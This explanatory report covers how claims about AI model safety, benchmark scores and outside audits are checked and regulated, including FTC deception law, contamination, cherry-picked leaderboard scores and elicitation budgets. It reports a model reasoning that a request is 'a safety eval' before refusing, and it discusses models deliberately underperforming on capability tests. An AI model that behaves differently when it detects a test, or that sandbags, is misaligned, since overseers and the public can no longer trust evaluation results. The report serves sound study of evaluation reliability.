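# How claims about AI safety evaluations and third-party certifications are verified and regulated

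## What is a claim about AI safety, and who has a say over it?

Companies that build artificial intelligence make public claims about how well their models perform, how the company tested them, which outsiders examined them, and why people can trust them. These claims appear in launch posts, advertisements, technical reports and sales pitches, and users can check very few of them. Two older bodies of practice bear on whether the claims are reliable. Advertising and consumer-protection law governs what a seller may tell a buyer, and conformity assessment is the testing, auditing and certifying of things against written standards. Since 2025, a few US states have added statutes for developers of the most capable ("frontier") models.

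A made-up product announcement, of a fairly ordinary kind, gives an idea of what there is to check:

> Alder 4 scores 91% on a leading graduate-level science benchmark. We found no dangerous capability in our pre-release testing. The Wexcombe Institute, an independent laboratory, also tested the model. We hold ISO/IEC 27001 certification. Alder 4 is our safest model yet.

### The kinds of claim

A benchmark score is a capability claim, a statement about what an AI system can do or how accurately it does it. The claim is modest, since anyone with the same questions and settings could try to reproduce the number. Problems tend to start when marketing copy turns a score of 91% into "reasons like a scientist". *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford HAI, separates a criterion, which people can measure directly (arithmetic accuracy, say), from a construct such as intelligence,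 which they can't. High arithmetic accuracy is decent evidence that a model will serve as a calculator, but poor evidence that it is intelligent.

A safety claim is a statement that an AI system lacks some dangerous ability or behaviour, or that its safeguards work. An example is "We found no dangerous capability." Strictly, this means only that the developer looked for dangerous capabilities and found none, but most readers will take it to mean that the system has none. How much those two meanings differ depends on how thorough the search was.

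The same sentence also contains a process claim, a statement about what the developer did, in this case that it ran tests before release. Process claims are in principle the easiest to settle, because they concern past events that leave records. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, distinguishes verification, which confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true, from validation, which confirms only that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. "We tested Alder 4 in March" can be verified, while "Alder 4 is safe for classrooms" can at best be validated.

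Naming the Wexcombe Institute makes the developer's sentence an endorsement as well as a process claim. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, defines an endorsement as a promotional message that consumers are likely to take as reflecting the views or findings of someone other than the advertiser. Under the FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), an organisation's name or seal can be enough, even if Wexcombe never praised anything. The FTC gives the example of an imaginary "American Institute of Science" that approves car parts. If a parts manufacturer set up the institute, the advertisement is deceptive. Even if the institute is genuine, the advertisement may be deceptive unless the institute ran valid tests and the results support the message.

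The ISO/IEC 27001 line is a certification claim, meaning that a third party has stated in writing that a product or organisation meets a named standard. The FTC says that a company that pays a substantial share of the cost of outside research should disclose the payment if it advertises the findings. The company need not disclose a reasonable fee for a certificate, because buyers expect certificates to cost something.

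"Our safest model yet" might be a factual claim or mere puffery, and deciding which requires the legal test described below.

### Who checks what, against which standard

Marketing departments use "tested", "audited", "certified" and "accredited" almost interchangeably. The activities behind the words differ a lot.

An evaluation is a test of a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards under stated conditions. Anyone can run one, including the developer, and it doesn't need a pass mark. In *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Carnahan and Phelps (2018) point out that testing does not include an attestation, which is a formal statement that something has met its requirements. Someone still has to decide whether a score of, say, 91% is good enough for a particular use.

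ISO/IEC defines an audit as a process of gathering information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it fulfils requirements that exist before the audit starts. Under that definition, a company can audit itself. People who write about AI usually mean something narrower, an outside check that draws on non-public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Nothing in the Alder announcement suggests that Wexcombe had such access, and it may only have run an evaluation. The paper also describes an "expectations gap", in which the public tends to believe that an audit guarantees, for instance, the absence of fraud, while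 auditors work to a more limited mandate.

Gaia-X's *Certification*, a glossary page from a European data-infrastructure project, gives the current ISO/IEC definition of certification as third-party attestation about whatever the certifier has assessed, except accreditation. A manufacturer that attests to its own product issues a supplier's declaration of conformity. According to Carnahan and Phelps, companies generally use such declarations where a failure would do little harm, where suitable penalties exist, or where someone can get bad products off the market. An AI company's statement that it "found no dangerous capability" is roughly a supplier's declaration without a standard to conform to. It is doubtful that frontier AI meets any of these three conditions. A company can, within hours, withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one whose weights (the numbers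 that make up the model) it has published.

The choice of standard matters as much as the signature on the certificate. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. If the worry is electrical safety, a standard that covers the cord but not the heating element is not enough. ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for managing information security, and certifiers who apply it examine an organisation's policies and procedures. Like the cord standard, it is not enough for a reader who worries about what Alder 4 might do.

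In accreditation, an authoritative body checks that a certifier or laboratory is competent and independent, but does not assess the product itself. Accreditation bodies largely attest for themselves that they follow the standard for accreditors, though systems of peer assessment exist to back this up.

All of this depends on what "independent" means. ISO/IEC classifies checkers by their relation to the thing they check. The provider is the first party, anyone with a user's interest in the thing (such as a customer) is a second party, and a third party is independent of the provider and has no such interest. An outside firm that acts on the provider's behalf and under its control still counts as first party. So if Wexcombe took its instructions from Alder's developer, its testing was first-party testing.

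### When a claim is deceptive

US federal law judges claims about AI by the same general test as other claims, under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which outlaws unfair or deceptive acts or practices. The FTC's Policy Statement on Deception (1983) lists three elements of deception. There must be a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. The agency judges it from the standpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, which means likely to affect the consumer's choices or conduct regarding the product. The agency need not show that anyone was actually misled.

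In practice, much of the argument is about what a statement means, which the FTC judges by the net impression of the whole message. Listerine's label once carried the words "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a line about colds and sore throats. The Commission found that by placing them together, the company had told people that the mouthwash could cure or prevent colds. The Alder announcement is built the same way. A developer that writes "we found no dangerous capability", and adds at once that an independent laboratory "also tested the model", leaves readers thinking that the laboratory found nothing either. If Wexcombe tested only for political bias, or did find something, the developer would have a problem even though every sentence was true, because the message as a whole would be misleading.

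A seller is liable for a false meaning that reasonable consumers could take from a claim, even if another reasonable reading is accurate. Misleading a significant minority of those consumers is enough. But sellers are not liable for every misreading. In the FTC's example, a baker is not liable when someone mistakenly thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. Fine print may not correct a misleading headline, so a developer that states the limits of its testing deep inside a technical report should not rely on that to correct the launch post.

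The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it presumes the same of claims that significantly involve health or safety. In a 1972 case against the tyre maker Firestone, it demanded "scrupulous accuracy" about safety. Firestone's customers were going to drive on the tyres themselves, whereas a claim that a chatbot won't help a stranger build a weapon concerns the safety of people who aren't its customers, and a subscriber might not care about it. The FTC would still presume that such a claim is material if it was express, but it considers evidence offered in rebuttal, and a developer's lawyers would probably offer some.

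Puffery is praise too vague to test. The FTC generally leaves alone "obviously exaggerated or puffing representations" that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, and subjective claims about things like taste or smell. "You'll love Alder 4" is puffery, but "Our safest model yet" probably isn't, or at least it would be risky to assume so. It compares the model with a definite set of others on a quality the company says it tests for, and a reader could well expect results behind it. Context also matters. The Commission refused to treat "electronic miracle" as puffery when a company used it to describe a television antenna, because the grossly exaggerated claims around the phrase led buyers to give it more credence. Adding "we believe" doesn't help much, because the FTC generally regards expert opinion as a representation of fact, and most people will see a developer as the expert on its own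 model.

A company can also make a claim by implication. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that applies the three-part test to the output of AI systems. According to Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026), the agency holds that AI companies have represented for years, openly or by implication, that their systems aim at the most accurate output possible. Secretly steering the answers would then be deceptive, but errors caused by the limits of the technology would not by themselves be deceptive. The proposal creates no new duties, and federal courts already accept that the FTC's authority covers implied misrepresentations and half-truths, according to National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle*.

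### How much evidence is enough

An advertiser can break the law by making a true claim without evidence for it. Under the reasonable-basis rule, a company must hold evidence, which lawyers call substantiation, for an objective claim before publishing it. The rule comes from the FTC's 1972 decision in a case against Pfizer. According to BBB National Programs' *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s* (2021), the agency reasoned that a consumer "should not be compelled to enter into an economic gamble" to find out whether a product performs as promised. In its later policy statement on substantiation, the FTC (1984) explained that anyone who makes an objective claim also implies that they have grounds for it. If they have none, the claim is deceptive because that implication is false, even if the claim itself is true.

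How much evidence a company needs depends first on what it said. An advertiser who writes "tests prove" must have at least the evidence it claims to have. Similarly, a company that writes "In our pre-release testing we found" must have run tests before release, and arguably those tests must have been capable of finding something.

Where an advertisement gives no hint of its support, the FTC weighs six factors:

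- the type of claim
- the product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of developing the evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

There is no formula for combining the factors that determine how much evidence a claim needs. For a safety claim about a frontier model, the consequences of being wrong raise the requirement, and the expense of thorough testing lowers it somewhat. Expert opinion is harder to apply. Fields like drug testing have established standards for adequate evidence, but in AI, as Brundage and colleagues observe, even the standards for how companies should work with outside assessors are only beginning to form. A developer and the FTC could therefore each find respectable experts to back them.

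A developer must have adequate evidence for a safety claim before publishing it. If it publishes on Monday and finishes its tests on Friday, it broke the rule on Monday, even if the tests support the claim. The FTC may consider later evidence when deciding whether to bring a case, whether the earlier evidence was adequate, or how broad an order to seek, but it does not have to.

The rule also requires a company to hold its evidence but not to publish it. The FTC asks individual firms for substantiation through non-public requests, and it expects to disclose such investigations only rarely before they end. The rule therefore gives readers of the Alder announcement no access to the test results. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, wanted a heavier burden on developers. Its *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) argued that those who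 release AI systems should be responsible for proving that the systems perform as claimed, for as long as they are in use.

The British equivalent is the CAP Code, an industry code. The law firm HSF Kramer explains that rule 3.1 forbids materially misleading advertising and rule 3.7 requires advertisers to hold evidence for their claims. In the European Union, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading statements and omissions that are likely to change an average consumer's decision. It also lets courts and authorities require traders to prove their factual claims.

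### The audience decides who has jurisdiction

The FTC has traditionally focused on consumers, but many of its recent cases over exaggerated AI claims involve marketing to other businesses. Mondaq's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026) reports that the same standards of deception and substantiation apply when the buyer is a sophisticated company.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices claims made to investors. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, settled SEC charges of making false and misleading statements about their use of AI. Delphia had made its statements in SEC filings, in a press release and on its website. Global Predictions had made its statements only on its website and social media, according to HSF Kramer. So an ordinary web page can count as a statement to investors, and the Alder announcement could concern both agencies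 if the developer has shares to sell. Statements to a regulator are governed by the statute that requires them, and knowingly making a false statement to a US federal agency can itself be a crime.

A claim's audience affects what it means as well as who has jurisdiction over it. When a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it, so it reads a drug advertisement for doctors in light of what doctors know. Machine-learning researchers may understand what "no dangerous capability found" does not rule out. If the marketing team copies the phrase from a technical report into an app store listing, it reaches different readers and may legally be a different claim.

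An agency with jurisdiction over a claim may still choose not to act on it. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* describes a "dual approach" under the Trump administration's AI policy. The FTC has cut back on enforcement over what AI products can do, but it still pursues companies that make false statements about those capabilities. Its scrutiny extends to the largest developers. SecurityWeek's *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed an inquiry into those two companies and others.

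### Three points of control

Outsiders can intervene before a claim is published, give nonbinding advice on it, or challenge it after publication.

| Point of control | Example | What the body does |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication (pre-clearance) | Clearcast, UK | Reviews television advertisements before they air |
| Advice or recommendation | National Advertising Division, US | Reviews national advertising and recommends changes, without the force of law |
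| After publication (post-hoc enforcement) | Federal Trade Commission, US | Investigates claims and brings cases against deceptive ones |

Pre-clearing a claim differs from licensing a model. Clearcast has a say over what an advertisement tells viewers about a product, but not over whether the product goes on sale. Proposals for mandatory certification of AI systems before release would control the product itself. NTIA thought it impractical to require certification for every AI system and noted a concern that licensing would favour established companies, though it also found strong support among some commenters for licensing high-risk foundation models.

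A company approved by one body can still face action from another. The FTC has said that a favourable finding from a self-regulatory group will not automatically shield a company from prosecution, and that an unfavourable one will not automatically lead the agency to act.

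## Why is it hard to tell whether a safety or capability claim is true?

An agency reviewing a claim about an AI model, or a customer who wants to rely on that claim, has to decide whether the developer's evidence supports it. This is harder when the reported number is correct but doesn't support the claim in the launch post than when the number is made up.

### From a score to a claim

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for checking AI claims. The Stanford HAI brief on validating such claims summarises this paper. The person checking first states the claim exactly, then identifies what someone actually tested, and then asks whether that evidence supports the claim. This last step assesses validity, which is how far evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score.

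On this view, whether a test is valid depends on the claim it is used to support. An arithmetic score can support the claim that a model will work as a calculator without supporting the claim that it is intelligent.

Salaudeen and colleagues borrow five kinds of validity from psychometrics, the study of psychological testing. Their main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that developers often cite.

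| Kind of validity | What to ask | The GPQA example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover the ground that the claim covers? | Experts wrote the questions, but may have left out parts of the three sciences |
| Criterion | Do scores predict, or agree with, an accepted outside standard? | Human experts outscore non-experts, but that doesn't show that a model's score predicts its results on real graduate exams |
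| Construct | Does the test measure the abstract ability, and only that? | A high score may reflect memorised facts instead of scientific reasoning |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | A model may do worse when it has no options to choose from |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? | An employer may replace staff with a system that is only good at multiple-choice questions |

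How much each kind of validity matters depends on how far the claim goes beyond what was tested. "Alder 4 answers graduate-level multiple-choice science questions accurately" is a claim about the thing tested, so content and external validity are the main worries. "Alder 4 would pass a PhD qualifying exam" is about a different result that can also be measured, so criterion validity matters most. Supporting the claim "Alder 4 reasons like a scientist" requires all five kinds, plus an account of how abstract abilities relate to one another and to test results. Psychologists have developed such accounts for human intelligence, but Salaudeen and colleagues find that AI research still lacks one.

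Such mismatches can lead to legal trouble, as they did for Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text. The framework won't settle every dispute, though. Salaudeen and colleagues grade each claim as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient, and describe these grades as subjective.

The same reasoning applies to safety scores. In red teaming, testers attack a model to make it misbehave, and developers often compare models by the share of attacks that succeed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that using the same procedure on two models is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. If Alder's developer collected attacks that worked on Alder 3, trained Alder 4 to resist them, and ran the same attacks again, the success rate would fall a lot. But the claim "our safest model yet" would then be based on attacks that competent attackers would no longer use.

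### Test questions in the training data

If a model saw the test questions during training, its score partly measures recall. Researchers call this contamination, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides unusually direct evidence of it. The study covered 20 benchmarks and four public base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Some models went on to write other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of this was in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote four consecutive programming problems word for word, including a typo ("examble") in the original.

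The researchers then recalculated every average with the recited questions marked wrong. ERNIE's fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which took it from first place among the four to last. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points. The adjusted figure may understate ERNIE's ability, since the model might have solved some of those questions anyway. On one coding benchmark its score drops from 100 to 3.66, which is surely too low. The method can also miss questions that a model absorbed but didn't recite.

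Contamination does more damage when the test itself has faults. In 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks that most leading developers came to cite. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models didn't solve consistently, and 59.4% of them had serious flaws. Some hidden tests, for example, required a function name that wasn't in the task description. That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a score much above 84% would be better evidence of leaked answers than of skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI also probed three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task text for at least some tasks. OpenAI has stopped reporting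 scores on the benchmark.

Contamination inflates scores much more on some benchmarks than on others. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed contaminated tasks from the results of the ten best submissions on two leaderboards. Success rates fell by up to 11.8% in relative terms on SWE-bench Verified and by up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench. On SWE-bench Verified, the drop was above 20% for bugs rated at one to four hours of work and below 10% for quicker ones. This weakens developers' more impressive claims, which rest on results from hard tasks.

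An outsider can look for signs of memorisation by changing the questions slightly. In *Benchleaking*, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 83.8% on 89 coding tasks in their original form and 68.0% on modified versions. The drop suggests memorisation but doesn't prove it, because the modified tasks may be harder. Developers can also screen their own results. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe leaving problems that showed signs of memorisation out of the headline scores. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes leakage checks and a second score on a cleaner subset of the questions.

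### Reporting the best of many

Developers can also get a flattering score by taking many measurements and publishing one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They found that some companies could test several private variants of a model and publish only their chosen variant's score. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in the run-up to releasing Llama 4.

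Choosing the best score inflates the result even if the variants are equally good. Suppose ten variants share a true score μ, and luck moves each measured score up or down independently, following a normal curve with standard deviation σ. The best of the ten stays below μ + zσ only if all ten do, and the probability of that is

Φ(z)¹⁰

where Φ(z) is the chance that a single score stays below that level. Setting the expression to one half gives Φ(z) = 0.933 and z = 1.50. So half the time, the best of ten identical variants will beat its true score by more than 1.5 standard deviations. The average excess is slightly higher, at 1.54σ.

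Now suppose that every variant of Alder 4 would average 88% in the long run, with a σ of 2 points. If the developer tests ten variants, it can expect the highest score to be about 88 + 1.54 × 2, or 91%, through luck alone. The developer ran all ten tests honestly, and the claim "Alder 4 scores 91%" is true in a narrow sense. But if the developer tested the chosen variant again, it should expect a score of 88%.

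Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores' error margins overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company exploits that noise when it keeps the higher score. The margins were roughly ±21 points. If those are 95% intervals, the standard deviation (σ) is about 11 points, and the best of ten identical copies would gain 16 or 17 points on average, about the same as the 17-point gap between the two copies.

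LMArena's better argument is that the bias fades. Once a company picks and releases a variant, new votes on it are unbiased and gradually outweigh the earlier lucky ones. LMArena put the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also dismissed the much larger gains in the paper's simulation, because their size depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants differ. If the variants really do differ, picking the best is just good engineering. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought LMArena's public replies didn't address the main point, which was that vendors could cherry-pick one score and quietly withdraw the rest.

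The site, now called Arena, still lets developers test many variants. Under the April 2026 policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena treats a score that includes pre-release votes as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes. This should eventually correct the leaderboard, but not a launch-day announcement that quotes the preliminary score.

### Weak attempts to draw out an ability

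A model's score also depends on how hard the testers try. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, with good prompts, suitable tools and enough computing time. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim without a description of the elicitation is only a claim about one testing configuration.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measured how models' hacking performance changed with the number of tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) they could use before stopping. It tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated computer networks. Raising the limit from 10 million tokens to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The operator needed no particular skill to get this gain.

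UK AISI later ran frontier models with large computing budgets in other fields, including software engineering, mathematics and healthcare. It concluded that tests with fixed budgets can systematically underestimate what AI agents can do, especially newer models. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that success rates across seven benchmarks rose by up to 25% with more computing time.

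Weak elicitation understates what a model can do, which hurts a company promoting its model's abilities but helps one that wants to report that its model can't do something dangerous. The company usually sets the testing budget, and there is no obvious right amount. UK AISI notes that too large a budget wastes money on tokens that add nothing to the estimate. A developer can therefore have legitimate reasons to stop early.

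### The tested version and the deployed one

In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena, and users who tried the model wondered why. The news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* relays a likely explanation, that Meta had entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality". Arena's current policy covers part of this problem. A developer that wants a leaderboard score for a model available early on Arena must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two turn out to differ.

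The same model can score very differently depending on how it is run. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes tests by Epoch AI, a research organisation, which ran the open model GLM-4.6 through 15 companies that host it. The model scored around 80% on a version of GPQA through some hosts and below 40% through others. Epoch AI traced such differences to faults like cut-off answers and token limits lower than advertised. Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and steers it through a task. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points, and another model's by up to 15.

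Testers sometimes deliberately change the version of a model they test. When US and British government evaluators compared the Chinese model Kimi K3 with American models, they switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, according to NIST, the US standards agency. This is a reasonable way to measure the most a model can do, but the public uses versions with the safeguards on. Testing with safeguards on measures whether the protected product behaves safely, but gives little reassurance about what would happen if somebody got around them. A safety claim should therefore state which version its evidence comes from.

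Claims can also go out of date, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors attach conditions to their findings, and that a finding lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold.

### Models that recognise a test

A safety test is a less reliable guide to how a model behaves in ordinary use if the model can tell it is being tested. *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, by the biology software company LatchBio, gives examples from a test of whether models refuse hazardous biological requests. In one, Kimi K3 began its written reasoning by considering what "the grader" would check, then wrote, "presumably this is a safety eval checking whether the model refuses", before refusing the request.

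The refusal counts as a pass, but the transcript doesn't show whether Kimi K3 would have refused a real customer. To find out, testers would have to send the same request many times, with and without the signs of a test, and compare the refusal rates. They would also have to be confident that the requests without those signs looked like ordinary use. A model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, so a transcript that doesn't mention a test is only weak evidence that the model didn't recognise one.

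Unlike with contamination or a small budget, more testing of the same kind doesn't help with this problem. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, it will pass every further test it detects. How much this distorts published safety results is much less certain than how much contamination distorts coding scores, where researchers have at least measured drops.

### How many cases a low error rate takes

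Even without these problems, some claims are hard to verify because someone would have to check so many cases. Suppose a company advertises that its software for summarising hospital records makes fewer than 1 serious error in 100,000 summaries, a claim much like one made by the healthcare AI company Pieces Technologies. How many summaries would someone have to check to verify it?

Call the true error rate p. The chance that n independent summaries contain no serious error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the claim at 95% confidence, a clean result has to be improbable if the claim is false, with a chance of at most 5%:

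(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because −ln(0.05) is 2.996. If p is 1 in 100,000, the company needs to check about 300,000 summaries and find no serious errors. At two minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours, or more than five years for one full-time reviewer.

If the company finds a single error in 300,000 summaries, the observed rate is 0.33 in 100,000, well below the advertised limit. But the 95% upper bound on the true rate is now about 1.6 in 100,000, so the data no longer support the claim. The company would have needed about 474,000 summaries with no more than one error, because 4.74 replaces 3 in the formula. It also has to set the rules in advance. If it extended the test from 300,000 to 474,000 summaries only after seeing an error, a product that is only just bad enough to fail would have a nearly 8% chance of passing,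 instead of 5%.

Good products can also fail this test. If the true error rate is 1 in 200,000, half the advertised rate, the company has only a 22% chance of getting through 300,000 summaries without an error.

The figure of 300,000 is a best case because it assumes that reviewers catch every serious error. If they miss one in five, the requirement rises to 375,000. It also assumes that the cases are independent, so a hundred summaries of the same patient's record shouldn't count as a hundred cases. Finally, it assumes that the summaries resemble the ones customers will produce and that the software stays the same throughout. A company that updates its model every month would need to finish the checking within the month or argue that the updates don't matter.

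### Why "no dangerous capability found" is harder to support than "can do X"

A claim that a model can do something requires at least one genuine success. UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks, and the model succeeded on one of them. The institute concluded that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended systems on its own. It stopped testing at 100 million tokens, while performance was still rising, but this didn't weaken the conclusion because more tokens could only have shown the model to be more capable.

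Positive claims can also be wrong. The model may have memorised the answer or got lucky once in a thousand attempts, and "can do X reliably" is a statistical claim like the one about hospital summaries. But the person making a positive claim knows what to look for.

A developer that reports no dangerous capability is claiming an upper limit on what the model can do, but testers may find nothing either because the model lacks the ability or because they missed it. The rule of three is not much help here because it assumes that cases arrive at random, whereas an attacker searches for the one approach that works. A phrase that switches off a model's safeguards every time could easily be missing from 300,000 ordinary prompts.

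Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, spell out what such a claim takes for granted. Evaluators usually list the ways in which a model could cause harm, design safer stand-in tasks for each, and try to get the model to do them. If it can't, they infer that it probably lacks the dangerous ability. For that to follow, three things have to be true:

- The list has to include every route to serious harm.
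- Success at the stand-in task has to be necessary for the real one. Suppose testers check whether a model can write a computer virus from scratch. If it can't, but it can repair a broken virus that someone pastes in, the failed test was no reassurance.
- The testers have to draw out everything the model can do, including when the model deliberately underperforms.

Barnett and Thiergart think a developer could perhaps justify these assumptions where the danger is people misusing a model. The testers would need better access than any attacker, for instance to a version without safety training, and would need to understand the threat at least as well as attackers do. They don't see how anyone could currently justify the assumptions where the danger is a model acting on its own, because such a model might find ways to cause harm that no human thought of. They want developers to publish their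 assumptions and defend them before outside experts. They think evaluators should keep testing even where the assumptions fail, but that nobody should then present the results as an argument that the model is safe.

Negative claims can still be fairly convincing when there is a wide margin. If a model with its safeguards off and a generous budget fails at tasks far easier than the dangerous one, it is reasonable to think that the dangerous one is out of reach. UK AISI's simulated networks are easier targets than real ones, so failing badly on them is some evidence that a model would also fail on real ones. But the margin has been shrinking. On the institute's 32-step corporate network, with a budget of 10 million tokens, the 2024 version of GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. The best single run in the study, at any budget, completed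 22. A developer could have written "we found no dangerous capability" about GPT-4o with some confidence, but the same statement about later models depends much more on the assumptions behind it.

### Why outsiders can't simply repeat the tests

Confidentiality makes it hard to check a doubtful result about a frontier model by repeating the experiment, as researchers would in most sciences. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether a company softened or withheld unfavourable findings. Some of the missing detail is legitimately secret because it would help competitors or thieves. An outsider with an ordinary customer account is also testing a different system from the developer, because the account comes with safeguards on. If the model refuses a task, the outsider can't tell whether it could have done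 it.

Tests for the most serious dangers contain hazardous information. A convincing test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon includes the questions an attacker would need answered, and its marking scheme includes the answers. LatchBio redacted its biosecurity tasks before publishing its examples, and it describes such redaction as customary in the field. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to disclose their assumptions, but they make an exception for disclosures that would alert malicious people to new threats.

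Secrecy also has a scientific use, since a private test can't leak into training data the way a public one does. OpenAI drew this lesson from SWE-bench Verified and asked the industry to invest in privately written benchmarks. Private tests give cleaner scores because models may have memorised the public ones, but outsiders can't repeat a private test, so they mostly have to take its score on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose letting a small number of independent auditors see the confidential material, and grading how much confidence each audit justifies on a scale of AI Assurance Levels. Everyone else would depend on what the developer let those auditors see and publish.

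## What do outside evaluators of AI models actually verify?

A few outside organisations see more of a frontier model than its customers can, and developers often cite them. These organisations mostly measure what a model does, and much less often verify a specific claim by its developer. Brundage and colleagues, who surveyed practice up to December 2025, say this is partly because developers' claims were often too vague to verify. For example, an outsider could confirm or refute "we ran all our hacking tests on the version we released", but would find it hard to know how to start checking "our safeguards are effective".

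### Who the evaluators are and who pays them

Governments run some of the largest testing teams. At the time of the survey, UK AISI reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had much less. Most private evaluators are small, specialized nonprofits. METR, which had between 21 and 50 staff, is best known for measuring the length of tasks AI agents can finish on their own. Apollo Research, which had 15 to 20 staff, concentrates on whether models deceive people, and SecureBio concentrates on biological risks. Brundage and colleagues estimated that the field employed only a few hundred people.

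Some of the paper's co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and similar organisations, so they stand to benefit from more audits. They are also among the few people with inside knowledge of how these arrangements work, and the survey relies on their experience where nothing has been published.

Taxpayers fund the government institutes, while philanthropists and the AI companies fund the private evaluators. Brundage and colleagues see a risk of "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they assess, and they say this happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator could pay instead. There is little evidence on how well these alternatives work, and Brundage and colleagues don't recommend one.

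Changing who pays evaluators would also leave them dependent on developers for permission to test new models early. Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer may hesitate to publish something that could lead the developer to refuse that permission.

### What they get to see

With black-box access, an evaluator sends a model inputs and reads the outputs, much as a customer does. Gray-box access also shows some of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning or the probabilities behind its choice of words. White-box access covers the model's weights and all its internal activity. An evaluator may also get training data, source code, internal documents, or a "helpful-only" version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests.

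Most evaluators in the survey had only black-box access. Access rarely began more than a few weeks before launch, and the time for testing often shrank to days. Companies also capped queries so tightly that tests dragged on, updated models halfway through an evaluation, or switched to weaker versions when their servers were busy, without telling the testers. They often declined to promise not to train on the test questions, and such training could contaminate later tests.

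When developers shared non-public information, evaluators mostly used it to look for dangerous abilities and, increasingly, for bad tendencies such as deception. They seldom examined how the company made decisions, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. Process claims mostly went unchecked because few evaluators saw the relevant records, even though these claims are in principle the easiest to settle.

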